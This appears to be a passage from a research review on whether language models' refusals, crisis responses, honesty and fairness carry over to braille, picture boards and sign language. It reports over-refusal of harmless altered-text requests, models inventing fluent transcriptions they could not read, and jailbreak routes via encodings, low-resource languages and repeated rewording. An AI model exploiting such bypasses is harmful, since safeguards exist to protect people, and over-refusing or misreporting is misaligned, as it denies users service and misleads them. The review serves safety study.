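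*BrailleBench* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on the same questions in English and in both grades of braille, with the instructions in English. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the models on school arithmetic and common-sense questions.

| Model | Arithmetic, English | Arithmetic, Grade 1 | Arithmetic, Grade 2 | Common sense, English | Common sense, Grade 1 | Common sense, Grade 2 |
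|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.3 | 89.8 | 67.9 | 88.6 | 86.9 | 34.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96.2 | 35.6 | 11.7 | 81.7 | 30.9 | 24.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 94.7 | 13.0 | 7.7 | 83.5 | 57.1 | 17.4 |

The Grade 1 scores probably overstate how well the models know braille. The tests used a standard computer code that represents each braille cell, or pattern of dots, with an ordinary keyboard character. Most Grade 1 letters look like normal letters in this code, so a question is largely readable as English with odd punctuation. With actual dot characters instead, Opus 4.8 scored zero on every test.

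That zero is hard to interpret, because the weaker Haiku 4.5 got some of the same questions right. The scoring treated empty answers and refusals as wrong, and the researchers couldn't see whether Anthropic's filters had blocked anything. Opus 4.8 also returned nothing for more than half of the Grade 2 common-sense questions. It may have failed to understand them, hit a length limit while decoding them or triggered a filter. Zhang and colleagues leave testing safety in braille to future work.

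Photographs of braille are even harder for models to read. In early 2025, most of the multimodal models tested in *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (2025) couldn't read even computer-made images of braille. In *Learning to Read Braille*, Jangra, Gawane and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 259 real images, using a separate benchmark also called BrailleBench. The table shows the share of images each system transcribed without a mistake.

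| System | Grade 1 | Grade 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.2 | 4.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 54.0 | 11.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with image-processing tools | 88.4 | 40.9 |
| Small Qwen model trained on braille | 87.0 | 61.4 |

The Grade 2 texts were about six times as long, which left more room for mistakes, and there were only 44 of them. Even so, the jump between the two GPT models shows that a rare channel can become usable quickly. The small Qwen model did well after training on about 277,000 computer-made images and no photographs. When trained on an older set of computer-made images, the same model got 96% right on similar images but only 3% on real Grade 1 photographs. For braille sent as text, special training also gave *BrailleLLM* (2025) abilities that general chat models lacked.

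Jangra and colleagues found that models often wrote fluent but wrong text instead of indicating that they couldn't read an image. A blind user could ask a harmless question and get an answer to a different one, as could a signer whose question was mistranslated.

### Refusing anything that looks unusual

*Impact of Non-Standard Unicode Characters on Security and Comprehension* (2024) found that some models of the time, including Claude 3 Opus, could produce braille content that broke their developers' policies. Mismatched generalisation would explain this the same way it explains GPT-4's early trouble with Base64. There appears to be no comparable braille test of the latest models.

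Newer research on other unusual characters points to the opposite problem. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaced ordinary letters with look-alike characters in 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on similar topics. It tested four small open models, all of which could usually read the altered text. The table gives the percentage of requests each model refused.

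| Model | Harmful, plain | Harmless, plain | Harmful, altered | Harmless, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92 | 10 | 99 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92 | 11 | 91 | 30 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95 | 16 | 93 | 48 |
| Mistral-7B | 38 | 1 | 91 | 63 |

A test with only harmful requests would rank Llama-3.1-8B as the safest model on altered text. But it refused the harmless requests just as often, so it was evidently reacting to the format rather than the content. The researchers measure this with the "harm gap", the difference between the two refusal rates:

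harm gap = refusal rate for harmful requests − refusal rate for harmless requests

The gap fell from 82 points in plain text to zero in altered text for Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 81 to 61 for Qwen2.5-7B.

The altered requests came with a message that the text was encoded. To separate the effect of this message from that of the altered characters, the researchers also sent the message with ordinary text. In two of the four models, the message made harmful and harmless requests hard to tell apart, and in a third the characters did. The result also depended on the encoding. With bold mathematical letters, Llama-3.1-8B kept a gap of 18 points between harmful and harmless requests, while Mistral-7B couldn't read the text and refused everything.

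None of this shows how current large models respond to braille, but a model that refused every message in braille characters would be useless to a blind person who wrote that way.

The 2024 study also tested SignWriting, a script for sign languages, but the models could not interpret its characters. Even a model that could decode them would still have to translate the sign language they represent.

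### Picture and symbol boards

Some people who cannot speak, often because of conditions such as cerebral palsy, autism or ALS, communicate by choosing pictures on a board or tablet. The tablet can speak or type the label of each picture, so a chatbot would usually receive a short string of words. One widely used free collection, ARASAAC, has 13,709 pictograms with labels in 38 languages, according to *Robust Multilingual Text-to-Pictogram Mapping for Scalable Reading Rehabilitation* (2026).

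It may be hard to work out what someone means from symbol labels, even though the labels themselves are easy to recover. Suppose someone chooses MEDICINE, MORE and SLEEP. They might be asking whether they can safely take more medicine to help them sleep, or saying that their medicine makes them sleep more. A language model can expand the labels into a full sentence, but whether the message looks dangerous then depends on the model's guess. Moure and colleagues warn that software that makes a message more fluent may change its meaning, and that this is especially serious in communication aids.

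The pictogram study works in the other direction, turning text into pictures for people learning to read. It is unclear how well current chatbots understand a sequence of symbols, or whether anyone has used such sequences to test their refusals.

### Tactile signing

Many deafblind people receive signing by resting their hands on the signer's hands. They can't see the grammar marked by raised eyebrows or a head shake, so the signer has to convey it by touch. Others use a manual alphabet, in which one person spells words onto the other's hand.

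To hold a conversation in tactile sign language, a machine would have to understand the person's signing and sign back into their hands. Engineers have mostly worked on signing back. *Low-Cost Open-Source Ambidextrous Robotic Hand with 23 Direct-Drive servos* (2025) presents a robotic hand for the ASL alphabet and cites earlier robots built to produce tactile ASL. A hand that only fingerspells converts English text letter by letter, which is much easier than translating it into ASL.

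No published model appears to read tactile signing, so there is nothing to test for refusal. Reading it by camera would also be hard because each person's hands hide part of the other's. In principle, a deafblind person who signs ASL could sign alone to a camera, have a translator such as SL2T turn the signing into English, and read the chatbot's answer on a braille display. The answer would only need to be converted from text to braille, but the request would still depend on the translation.

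## What should we expect when a harmful request is signed?

If a translator turns a signed request into correct English, a model should refuse it just as it would a typed one. A multimodal model that takes in the signing directly is less certain to refuse, although today's general models probably understand too little signing to help with a harmful request. The worst case would be a model that understands signing fairly well but hasn't learned to refuse harmful requests in it. These expectations are based on how sign language translators fail and how models refuse requests in other channels.

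### A harmful request on the translation route

Suppose somebody asks in sign language how to make a toxic gas and fingerspells the name of one ingredient. A translator such as SL2T turns the signing into an English sentence. The chatbot then receives an ordinary text request in English, probably the language in which it has had the most safety training, and a text filter can scan the request too. If the translation is accurate, there is no obvious reason for the chatbot to refuse signed requests more or less often than typed ones.

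A translation error can make a harmful request look harmless. If the translator gets the ingredient wrong, the English may look like an ordinary chemistry question, and the chatbot will answer it. But the answer will be about the wrong ingredient, so it won't help anyone make the gas.

To be dangerous, a translation error has to remove what makes the request look harmful and leave the rest intact. Suppose someone asks how to get into a neighbour's locked house, pointing to show whose house it is. If the translator misses the pointing and writes "my house", the chatbot may give advice that a burglar could use. Such errors are plausible, since *Lost in Translation, Found in Context* (2025) lists pointing and fingerspelling among the signs that were still difficult for its translation model. They are probably rarer than errors that spoil the request altogether.

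Recognition systems are especially likely to misread fingerspelled names. In *Recognising BSL Fingerspelling in Continuous Signing Sequences* (2026), a system for British Sign Language had a character error rate of 25% on one test set and 39% on a noisier one. If it had an independent 75% chance of reading each letter correctly, it would get an eight-letter name entirely right about 10% of the time (0.75⁸ ≈ 0.10). A translator can use context to correct many such mistakes, but its corrections can also be wrong. For example, the translator in *SignBind-LLM* (2025) turned the ambiguous glosses LOWER HOUSE into "basement" when the signer meant "lower body".

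The chatbot may not notice such errors, because the English can still read well, as *SONAR-SLT* (2025) warns.

### Losing a "not" or a question

Translation errors can also make a harmless request look harmful. Someone who asks which cleaning products they should not mix may seem to be asking which ones to mix. *Targeted Linguistic Analysis of Sign Language Models with Minimal Translation Pairs* (Karabüklü, Misra and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a translator handles this kind of distinction. It paired each of 1,275 ASL videos with two English sentences, one correct and one with a single deliberate change, such as a missing "not".

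They then calculated how surprising the translator found each sentence, given the video:

surprisal = −(1/n) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … + log p(xₙ)]

Here p(x₁) is the probability that the translator gives to the first piece of the sentence, p(x₂) is the probability of the second piece given the first, and so on. The translator gets a pair right if the correct sentence has the lower surprisal, so guessing would score 50%. The researchers repeated the test with the signer's face masked. The table gives the percentage of pairs the translator got right.

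| What the pair tests | Whole signer visible | Face masked |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 87 | 77 |
| Fingerspelled words | 78 | 72 |
| Negative sentence, with "not" removed from the wrong translation | 80 | 77 |
| Positive sentence, with "not" added to the wrong translation | 65 | 66 |
| Yes/no question marked only by raised eyebrows, against a statement | 9 | 9 |

The translator ranked the version without "not" above the correct translation for a fifth of the negative sentences, and ranked a version with an added "not" above it for about a third of the positive ones. Masking the face made little difference to either rate, so the translator was apparently detecting negation mostly from the hands rather than the head shake.

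The translator nearly always chose a statement over a yes/no question. "Can I take these together?" could therefore reach a chatbot as "I can take these together", which the chatbot might not treat as a request for advice. *Lost in Translation, Found in Context* reports both problems in a different translator, which often missed negations and sometimes confused questions with statements.

The questions marked only by eyebrows had one of the highest average BLEURT scores in the study, 52, although the translator got just 9% of those pairs right. SL2T's much higher score on another benchmark is therefore weak evidence about how often it drops a "not". SL2T is probably better at negation than this translator, because it was trained on far more ASL video, but Google DeepMind has not published comparable figures.

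### The same request on the direct route

On the direct route, an encoder turns the video of the person asking about toxic gas into vectors, and the language model has to infer the request from them. An input filter may have no English sentence to check. A filter on the answer would still work, because the model replies in text.

If the model doesn't interpret the signing correctly, it may describe a person moving their hands, or guess what the question is and answer that instead. If it does, refusal depends on whether the request's meaning affects the model's activations in much the same way when signed as when typed.

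Research on speech gives some reason to expect that safety training might carry over to signed requests. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, compared models that take in sound directly with pipelines that transcribe it first and pass the text to the same language model. One speech model, Ultravox, behaved almost exactly like its pipeline. When both sorted a news story into the wrong category, they chose the same wrong category 96% of the time. Words from the transcript also appeared in the model's internal activations, and the model needed that text information to do its tasks.

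A sign language model trained on videos with English captions might form something like an internal translation in the same way. The direct route would then work like translating first, with the usual refusals and translation errors. But another speech model, Qwen2-Audio, agreed with its pipeline much less, so this isn't guaranteed even for speech. Doing this is also harder for signing, because the model has to translate rather than transcribe. Billa didn't test refusal.

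### What a low harm rate can hide

A harmful request succeeds only if the model understands it, complies and gives an answer that someone could use. The share of signed requests that lead to harm is therefore:

harm rate = chance of understanding × chance of complying once understood × chance that the answer is usable

Each probability is conditional on the ones before it. The formula leaves out the rare case where a model misunderstands a request and gives a harmful answer by accident.

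The table covers three hypothetical models. It sets the last term to 1 and assumes that a model refuses every request it understands but doesn't comply with.

| Invented model | Understanding × complying = harm rate | Refused | Not understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05 | 5% | 90% |
| Middling | 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24 | 36% | 40% |
| Strong and well aligned | 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.048 | 90% | 5% |

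The weak model and the strong one have almost the same harm rate, but the weak model refuses 5% of the requests and the strong one refuses 90%. A test that reported only the attack success rate would make them look equally safe. If a developer improved the weak model's understanding of signing, its harm rate would rise and the difference would appear.

From the weak model to the middling one, understanding increases sixfold and compliance falls by only a fifth, so the harm rate rises almost fivefold (6 × 0.8 = 4.8). From the middling model to the strong one, understanding has little room left to grow and increases by a factor of about 1.6, while compliance falls to an eighth of its earlier level.

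The harm rate won't necessarily fall as understanding of signing improves. If better understanding didn't increase refusal, compliance would stay at 0.40 and the harm rate would keep rising, to 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38, as mismatched generalisation predicts. If refusal follows meaning closely, compliance may already be low when understanding first becomes useful, and the harm rate may hardly peak.

All of these figures are lower if unusable answers don't count as harmful. If only half of the middling model's harmful answers were detailed enough to help anyone, its harm rate would be 12% instead of 24%.

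### Real models that failed to understand

GPT-4 gave many unclear answers in Hmong and Guarani, an early example of a model giving fewer harmful answers because it understood the requests poorly. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) found the same pattern in multimodal models and named it "robustness-by-failure". Harmful text prompts in several low-resource languages had low attack success rates, even though the models hardly ever refused them.

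Answers that look like refusals may not be refusals. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) used an automated judge to classify 200 non-harmful answers in Chinese and Hindi from four fairly small models. The judge classified only 40% as genuine refusals, while 51.5% either declined because of the language or failed to produce a usable answer.

*Recoverable but Unused* (Bin Safi, 2026) separated understanding from refusal more thoroughly. The study tested ten open models on 200 harmful requests in Arabic, Hindi and English, and then on the same requests in unusual spellings. These were Arabizi (Arabic in Latin letters and digits), ITRANS (a standard Latin spelling of Hindi) and Leetspeak (English with digits in place of some letters). The table gives the average percentage of responses that were refusals and the percentage that were off topic. The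 rest were on topic or unusable.

| Language (unusual spelling) | Refusals, normal spelling | Refusals, unusual spelling | Off topic, normal spelling | Off topic, unusual spelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic (Arabizi) | 93.2 | 25.4 | 1.2 | 64.2 |
| Hindi (ITRANS) | 92.5 | 31.8 | 1.4 | 57.5 |
| English (Leetspeak) | 98.0 | 47.8 | 0.1 | 51.8 |

Only 1% of all 12,000 responses contained specific, usable harmful content, and no combination of a model and an unusual spelling exceeded 4.5%. Arabizi's attack success rate would be about 75% if every response that wasn't a refusal counted as a success, but most of those responses were unrelated to the request.

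However, the models could often work out what the requests meant. Qwen3-4B picked the correct meaning of Arabizi requests 78.5% of the time when the wrong options were similarly worded. Yet it refused only 5% of Arabizi requests and mostly wrote about other things. So "understanding" in the formula has to mean what the model understands while answering, which may be much less than it shows when asked what a message means.

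Bin Safi also had five of the models rewrite each request in its normal script, then answer the rewritten version. Gemma 3 4B's refusal rate for ITRANS requests rose from 34% to 86%. This is similar to a translation route, except that one model both translates and answers, and it suggests that putting a request into familiar text can restore refusal. When a model misread a harmful keyword as something harmless, it gave a harmless answer to the wrong question, as a chatbot might if a translator got a chemical's name wrong.

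The results showed a faint sign of the predicted rise in risk. Gemma 3 27B, the largest model, understood Arabizi best and had the highest rate of specific harm in it, at 4.0%. But it also refused 74% of the Arabizi requests, more than any other model. Better understanding seems to have increased refusal far more than harm in this case.

### Which comparison fits signing best?

Signing differs in some way from every channel that researchers have tested. The table compares the features that seem most likely to affect refusal.

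| Input | How the request is expressed | Needs an encoder | Written text in that language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed Yoruba | in words | no | little |
| Spoken Zulu | in words | yes, for sound | little |
| Slovenian text in an image | in words | yes, for images | plenty |
| Harmful video with a typed English question | partly by the scene | yes, for video | enormous amounts |
| Signed ASL | in signs | yes, for video | almost none |

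The V-DEAL study by Zhang and colleagues found high rates of harmful answers to questions about videos of harmful acts, but those rates are a poor guide to signing. In that study, the danger was visible in the scene, and the typed question often didn't mention it. Signing is also video, but the danger in a signed request is in what the person means. Nothing in the video needs to look dangerous, so a model that recognised every weapon on camera could still miss a signed request for one.

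Text shown as an image is a closer comparison to signing, because in both cases the request is language that reaches the model through a camera or an image encoder. Derner and Batistič found that presenting requests as images made little difference to refusal in English but weakened it considerably in Slovenian and several other languages.

The match is far from exact, however. Current models can usually read printed text in an image, and they know the words from pretraining, but most signs don't correspond to any written word. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* reports that harmful text in images worked much better in English than in other scripts, which gives an idea of what happens when a model can't read the image. Derner and Batistič found the reverse, but their seven languages all use the Latin alphabet, so their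 models could probably read more of the requests. Signed requests to a general model today are likely to resemble text in scripts it can't read, and Slovenian will become the better comparison as models improve.

Like signing, speech in a low-resource language is a signal that changes over time and varies between people. But a model can connect spoken Zulu to what it learned from written Zulu, including any safety training in that language. ASL has no comparable body of text, so a model has to connect signing to English, or directly to meaning.

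Arabizi is useful mainly as a warning that a model can have the information needed to interpret a message but not use it when answering. Because Arabizi is text, it provides little evidence about what a video encoder might lose.

### Will a gap appear?

The best evidence that it will comes from models that recognise harm but don't refuse. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three open models in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the high-resource languages and 43.9% in the low-resource ones. The researchers then used harmful and harmless prompts in the high-resource languages to compute a direction much like the refusal direction, and scored prompts in the other languages by how far along it they lay.

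Harmful prompts mostly scored higher than harmless ones, even in languages where the models often failed to refuse. But harmful prompts tended to score lower in low-resource languages, so fewer reached the level at which the models refuse.

Suppose a model refuses any prompt that scores above 5. If harmful English prompts score about 8 and harmless ones about 1, it refuses the harmful ones and answers the rest. If harmful prompts in another language score about 4 and harmless ones about −2, the model still separates them perfectly but refuses none of them. This challenges Wang and colleagues' explanation that harmful and harmless requests are too close together in weaker languages. Aziz and colleagues accept that poor separation causes some of the failures, but think it can't explain many of them.

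Something similar could happen to a signed request whose meaning a model has grasped. Video might also shift the score the other way. In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, including an image moved some models' activations towards refusal, whatever the image showed. A model could therefore refuse too few harmful signed requests or too many harmless ones, and we can't predict which from the text results.

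Comprehension has not guaranteed refusal in other multimodal tests either. Pan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-SafetyBench*, counted harmful answers only where a separate question showed that the model had understood the input:

conditional attack success rate = harmful answers to understood inputs / all understood inputs

This rate corresponds to the product of the last two terms of the harm formula. For Gemini 3 Pro, it was 7% for inputs in a single modality and 28% for inputs that combined sound, pictures or video, and text. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it rose only from 7% to 11%, so the gap depends heavily on the model.

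There is also good evidence that safety training carries over to other modalities. Recent models refuse harmful requests in plain English about as often in images, speech and video as in text. In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, strengthening a refusal direction found from text alone made three models refuse unsafe images more often than safe ones at most layers. The refusal mechanism learned from text evidently responds to some of what an image shows.

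Safety training in text can carry over to other modalities, even in a model with poor multimodal safety. Pan and colleagues trained MiniCPM-o-2.6 on a text-only safety dataset and again counted only inputs the model understood. Its rate of harmful answers fell from 50% to 27% for speech combined with text, and from 62% to 40% for images containing text. Both rates remained far above its 6% for text alone.

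A gap seems likely on the direct route in the first models that follow signed sentences moderately well, especially if their developers add signing without any signed safety data. The gap should be smaller in models that connect signing closely to English and already refuse harmful requests well in many languages. On the translation route, most of the gap should come from translation errors.

### An attacker can type

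Even a large gap might add little to total misuse. Someone looking for harmful instructions can type in English, reword the request many times or try another written language. Repeated rewording got Gemini 3 Flash to comply fully with 67% of harmful goals in the *MUSE* tests, and several open models still refuse fewer than half of harmful requests in low-resource languages. Signing a request usually requires fluency, and a translator only turns it into an English sentence that the attacker could have typed.

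Attackers may not always need to be fluent in a sign language. In 2023, people who spoke no Zulu could attack GPT-4 by using Google Translate, and software that generates signing could serve the same purpose on the direct route. At present it would probably garble many requests, since much of the meaning was lost when English replies were converted into signing in the SignGPT experiment by Li and colleagues.

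For a determined attacker, signing adds risk only when a signed request succeeds and every other method fails. Suppose typed attacks achieve 67% of goals and signed ones 24%, as with the middling model. Signing adds nothing if typing would have achieved all the same goals, and about 8 percentage points (0.24 × 0.33) if the two succeed independently. GPT-4's failures in four low-resource languages were spread over different requests, so signing would plausibly add some risk. That would still be a small part of the problem, and defending against typed attacks would do more to reduce misuse.

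This argument applies to people who choose a channel because it is easy to exploit, but most people who sign to a chatbot will do so because they prefer ASL. If someone signs a question about a dangerous dose during a crisis, the fact that they could have typed it won't protect them from a bad answer.

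## Do other values carry over, and what do signers lose if they do not?

Besides refusing harmful requests, models are trained to respond well to someone in distress, be honest about what they don't know, treat people fairly and answer harmless questions. Some models do this consistently across written languages, while others do it well in English and badly in other languages. A signer whose request is translated into English should mostly get the same treatment as someone writing in English, but the translation may not convey distress that another signer would notice at once.

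### An apology to a controlling partner

*Same violence, different answer* (Chang, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, 2026) tested seven models in nine languages on a request from a woman whose boyfriend wants to be able to see her location. She said no at first, he got upset, and now she wants help writing an apology in which she takes all the blame and agrees to the tracking. Her request is sincere, but the letter would help her partner control her. The researchers varied the boyfriend's reason and how upset he was, and collected 3,528 replies.

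They scored whether the model declined to write a letter that gave in to him. Separately, they scored how well the reply recognised her situation, with one point each for calling his behaviour controlling, telling her she wasn't at fault and treating the decision as hers.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined every time, in every language. The table gives the averages for the other five models.

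| Language | Declined to write the letter (%) | Recognition (0 to 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Hebrew | 76.1 | 2.18 |
| English | 70.0 | 1.96 |
| Catalan | 61.4 | 2.34 |
| Russian | 55.0 | 2.31 |
| French | 51.8 | 2.30 |
| Arabic | 50.4 | 1.75 |
| Spanish | 47.1 | 2.21 |
| Hindi | 36.1 | 1.80 |
| Chinese | 20.4 | 1.76 |

The amount of training data doesn't explain this order. Chinese has far more data than Hebrew or Catalan, but the models protected her least in Chinese. Poor comprehension is also an unlikely explanation, because models declined less often even in the language of their developer's home country. DeepSeek V4 Flash, from a Chinese company, declined in 84% of its English replies and 2% of its Chinese ones. Mistral Medium 3.5, from a French company, declined in 66% of its English replies and 13% of its French ones.

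Some models recognised the problem and wrote the letter anyway. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave in to the partner in 88% of its replies but averaged 2.36 points for recognition. In one reply it called his argument manipulation, then drafted a letter agreeing to share her location. Llama 4 Maverick declined 82% of the time but averaged only 0.76 points, so it often withheld the letter but told her little about why. A test that counted only refusals would rank Llama far above Gemini and miss Gemini's better recognition of the problem.

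The researchers tested only one scenario and looked only at the first reply, but the results show that a model can understand a language very well and still protect people poorly in it. If the same woman signed her request through SL2T, the chatbot would receive it in English, where most of these models did fairly well. A model that processed her signing directly might treat ASL the way DeepSeek treats English or the way it treats Chinese, and we couldn't tell which from its comprehension scores.

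### Moral judgments and fairness

Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, put moral questions to 13 open models in six languages. For one of their question sets, speakers of each language had supplied the answers, so the researchers could compare a model's Hindi verdicts with those of Hindi speakers. They scored the match with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For each verdict, such as "acceptable", P is the share of the model's uses that match the speakers' answers, and R is the share of the speakers' uses that the model reproduces. The final score averages over the verdicts, weighted by how common each one is. The models scored 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

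The models' reasoning varied less than their verdicts. Farid and colleagues found that one model's explanations (Qwen3.5-27B) relied mainly on consequences in every language except Hindi, where they relied more on duty. The researchers conclude that models apply much the same moral ideas everywhere instead of adopting those of each community.

The Hindi score may instead reflect the models leaning heavily towards one answer, in which case it would be weak evidence about their values. If there were two verdicts and the speakers' answers were evenly split, a model that always gave the same verdict would score about 0.33.

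Translating a Deaf person's question into English doesn't solve this problem, because a chatbot is likely to answer it as it would for a hearing person. Many Deaf people regard deafness as a cultural identity, while others regard it as a disability or as both. *We do use it, but not how hearing people think* (Huffman, Chen and colleagues, 2024) quotes a participant who complained that AI text mixes up people who embrace being Deaf with people who see it as a loss. A chatbot's advice to the parents of a deaf baby could differ greatly depending on which view it defaults to.

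Translation might reduce some kinds of unfairness. Chang and colleagues cite research in which chatbots gave worse service to people who wrote in minority dialects of English. Atwell, Bragg and colleagues note in *Nothing about us without us* (2025) that many Black signers in the United States use a distinct dialect, Black ASL. If a translator turns Black ASL into standard English, the chatbot has no dialect to react to. But if the translator learned from few Black signers, it will probably make more mistakes with their signing, and the unfairness will occur in the translation instead.

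### Honesty about uncertainty

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, gave three models 7,494 exam questions in each of five languages and told them to express how sure they were. They then calculated how often a model was wrong when it sounded certain:

overconfidence rate = wrong answers given with certainty / all answers given with certainty

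The researchers also showed bilingual people the opening words of a model's answers to hard geography questions, in English and in their other language, and had them decide whether to rely on each answer or look it up. Multiplying the two rates gives a rough estimate of how often a confident answer would mislead someone. The table gives the results for GPT-4o, as percentages.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
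|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident answers that were wrong | 11.3 | 16.0 | 15.4 | 14.9 |
| Confident answers that people relied on | 66.3 | 54.5 | 61.9 | 78.9 |
| Estimated share that would mislead | 7.5 | 8.7 | 9.6 | 11.7 |

Part of the difference arises because GPT-4o knew fewer of the answers outside English. It got 81% of all questions right in English and 76% to 78% in the other languages, but it didn't adjust its tone enough to reflect the lower accuracy.

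GPT-4o hedged far more in Japanese than in English, as Japanese speakers do. But the same bilingual participants relied on hedged answers more often in Japanese, which reduces the safety benefit of the extra hedging. All three models date from 2024, so the exact rates are out of date, but readers probably still respond to hedges in the same way.

Someone whose first language is ASL might likewise read "probably" or "I believe" in an English answer differently from a native English speaker. Translation also adds a source of error that the chatbot's confidence doesn't account for. Suppose a chatbot has a justified 95% confidence in its answer, but there is a 10% chance that the translator changed the question. The signer then has only about an 86% chance (0.90 × 0.95) of getting a correct answer to the question they asked, and the reply wouldn't show this.

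### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal seems to depend more on the model and the questions than on the language. In Neuwinger and colleagues' 60-language test, the over-refusal rate was 3.5% for Qwen3.5-27B and 31.8% for GPT-OSS-20B. In their second test, which used more elaborate prompts in 44 languages, the rates rose to 17.0% and 45.1%.

Aziz and colleagues found that their three models refused an average of 9.8% of harmless requests in low-resource languages and 43.9% of harmful ones, so the models failed mainly by answering requests they should have refused. *PowerBench* (2026), a test of how models handle requests that would shift power, cites similar evidence from other researchers, who found no clear difference between English and African languages in how often models refused harmless prompts.

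These rates are less certain than they look. In *TukaBench*, Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that a model may refuse a harmless prompt because it didn't understand it. They also found that an AI judge's labels for answers to harmful prompts matched those of native speakers for 80% of the answers in Swahili but only 57% in Amharic.

Signing could differ from these written languages, because video itself may make a model more cautious, as a blank image did with some models. On the direct route, a model could refuse to tell a signer how to kill a computer process, even though it would answer the same question if someone typed it.

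Extra safety training can also make models refuse more harmless requests. Neuwinger and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B on refusals and harmless answers in 44 languages. Its rate of harmful answers fell from 21.5% to 4.3%, but its refusal rate for harmless requests rose from 2.7% to 28.4%. A further round of preference training lowered that refusal rate only to 19.8%. The same two steps worked much better on Llama-3.1-8B, which ended up refusing 5.3% of harmless requests, close to where it started.

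Models can be too cautious about Deaf history as well. A participant in Huffman and colleagues' study asked two chatbots about the word "dumb". ChatGPT explained that it once meant "unable to speak" and described its history in relation to Deaf people. Microsoft's Copilot left that out. "Deaf and dumb" is now offensive, but a Deaf person may have good reason to ask where it came from.

### Distress that a transcript leaves out

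Someone who tells a chatbot that they are thinking about suicide needs support, so a refusal is usually the wrong response. For *DistressBench* (2026), clinicians wrote the user's side of 718 English conversations about suicide and self-harm and listed criteria for a good reply to each. The best of 25 models met 88.4% of the weighted criteria and the median model 71.4%, while the clinicians' own replies met 98.7%. When models met every criterion for recognising the crisis, they still missed at least one step towards getting the person help 35.3% of the time.

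*Between Help and Harm* (2025), an evaluation of five models, concludes that a developer's safety work affects crisis replies in ways that model size doesn't determine. The most capable chatbot may therefore not be the best one to confide in.

Many Deaf people in crisis cannot use a voice-only helpline and need a service that offers signing by video or at least text. But on the translation route the chatbot receives ordinary English, so unless the app indicates that the user is signing, it has no basis for suggesting anything other than a phone number.

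The translation may also hide how serious the situation is. If someone signs that they are fine, but slowly, with small movements and a tense face, the English translation may be only "I'm fine". *The Role of Facial Expressions and Emotion in ASL* (Kezar and Zhou, 2022) found that a simple program could use a signer's face alone to predict the broad emotional category of what they were signing. SL2T's pose landmarks may preserve some of this information, but the chatbot receives only the English sentence.

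Losing evidence of a person's distress could change a model's answer. In the apology-letter tests, some versions added that the partner couldn't eat or sleep and that this frightened the woman. The five inconsistent models could respond to her fear because it was stated in words, and they declined to write the letter in 56% of those cases, compared with 48% without the added distress.

On the direct route, a model at least sees the signer's face, but may not be able to interpret it. In *EmoSign*, Chua, Fang and colleagues (2025) had three Deaf signers label the emotions in 200 short ASL clips, then tested several models on the clips. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy averaged over the categories, weighted equally.

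| Task | Guessing | Video only | Video and English caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, neutral or negative | 33.3 | 40.7 | 52.1 |
| Main emotion, from ten options | 10.0 | 11.5 | 36.0 |

Without captions, GPT-4o identified none of the clips showing sadness or fear and 7% of those showing worry. With captions, it identified 79% of those showing worry. Some outputs from another model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, included the claim that "the exact content of the sign language cannot be determined without audio".

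Captions helped so much partly because the researchers picked the clips whose captions sounded most positive or most negative, so the words usually revealed the emotion. The test doesn't measure how a model would do with a calm sentence and a frightened face, which is the case that matters most here. GPT-4o is also an old model now.

Facial grammar makes a signer's feelings harder to read. A viewer who doesn't know ASL may mistake the furrowed brow of a question for annoyance. One of the EmoSign researchers, who is hearing and not fluent in ASL, also labelled the clips and tended to see neutral ones as negative. The models mostly erred towards neutral or positive. Either mistake could do harm, since a chatbot might treat a routine question about painkillers as a crisis or miss a real crisis.

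Even the Deaf signers often disagreed about the emotions in the clips. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, their agreement was 0.74 on whether a clip was positive or negative but only 0.33 on sadness. The clips averaged about five seconds and came without context, so people who know the signer would presumably do better. But a chatbot shouldn't draw firm conclusions from a face in a few seconds of video.

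A model that correctly recognises distress may still not act on it, just as some speech models could recognise a child's voice but did not adjust their answers for it.

### Checking an avatar's answer

When a chatbot answers in sign language, a system typically converts its text into glosses, the glosses into poses, and the poses into video of a person or an avatar. A safety filter can check the text before it is converted. Such filters now cover many written languages, and one is claimed to cover 119, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026). But each conversion can change the meaning, and a text filter can't check the finished video.

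Suppose the chatbot writes "Don't take these two medicines together". The filter approves it, and the system's records show a safe answer. If the glosses rely on a head shake for negation and the avatar's head stays still, the Deaf user sees advice to take them together.

One check is to have another program translate the signing back into English and run the filter on the result. This could catch many errors in the hand movements, but these programs make poor use of the face and head, so the check could easily miss that a head shake is absent. The program could also insert a "not" because the sentence makes more sense with one, and the filter could then pass a video that doesn't contain it.

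If a model generated signing directly, with no text in between, the text filter would have nothing to check beforehand. The only safeguards would be back-translation or a human viewer, and a human can't watch every reply in a live conversation.

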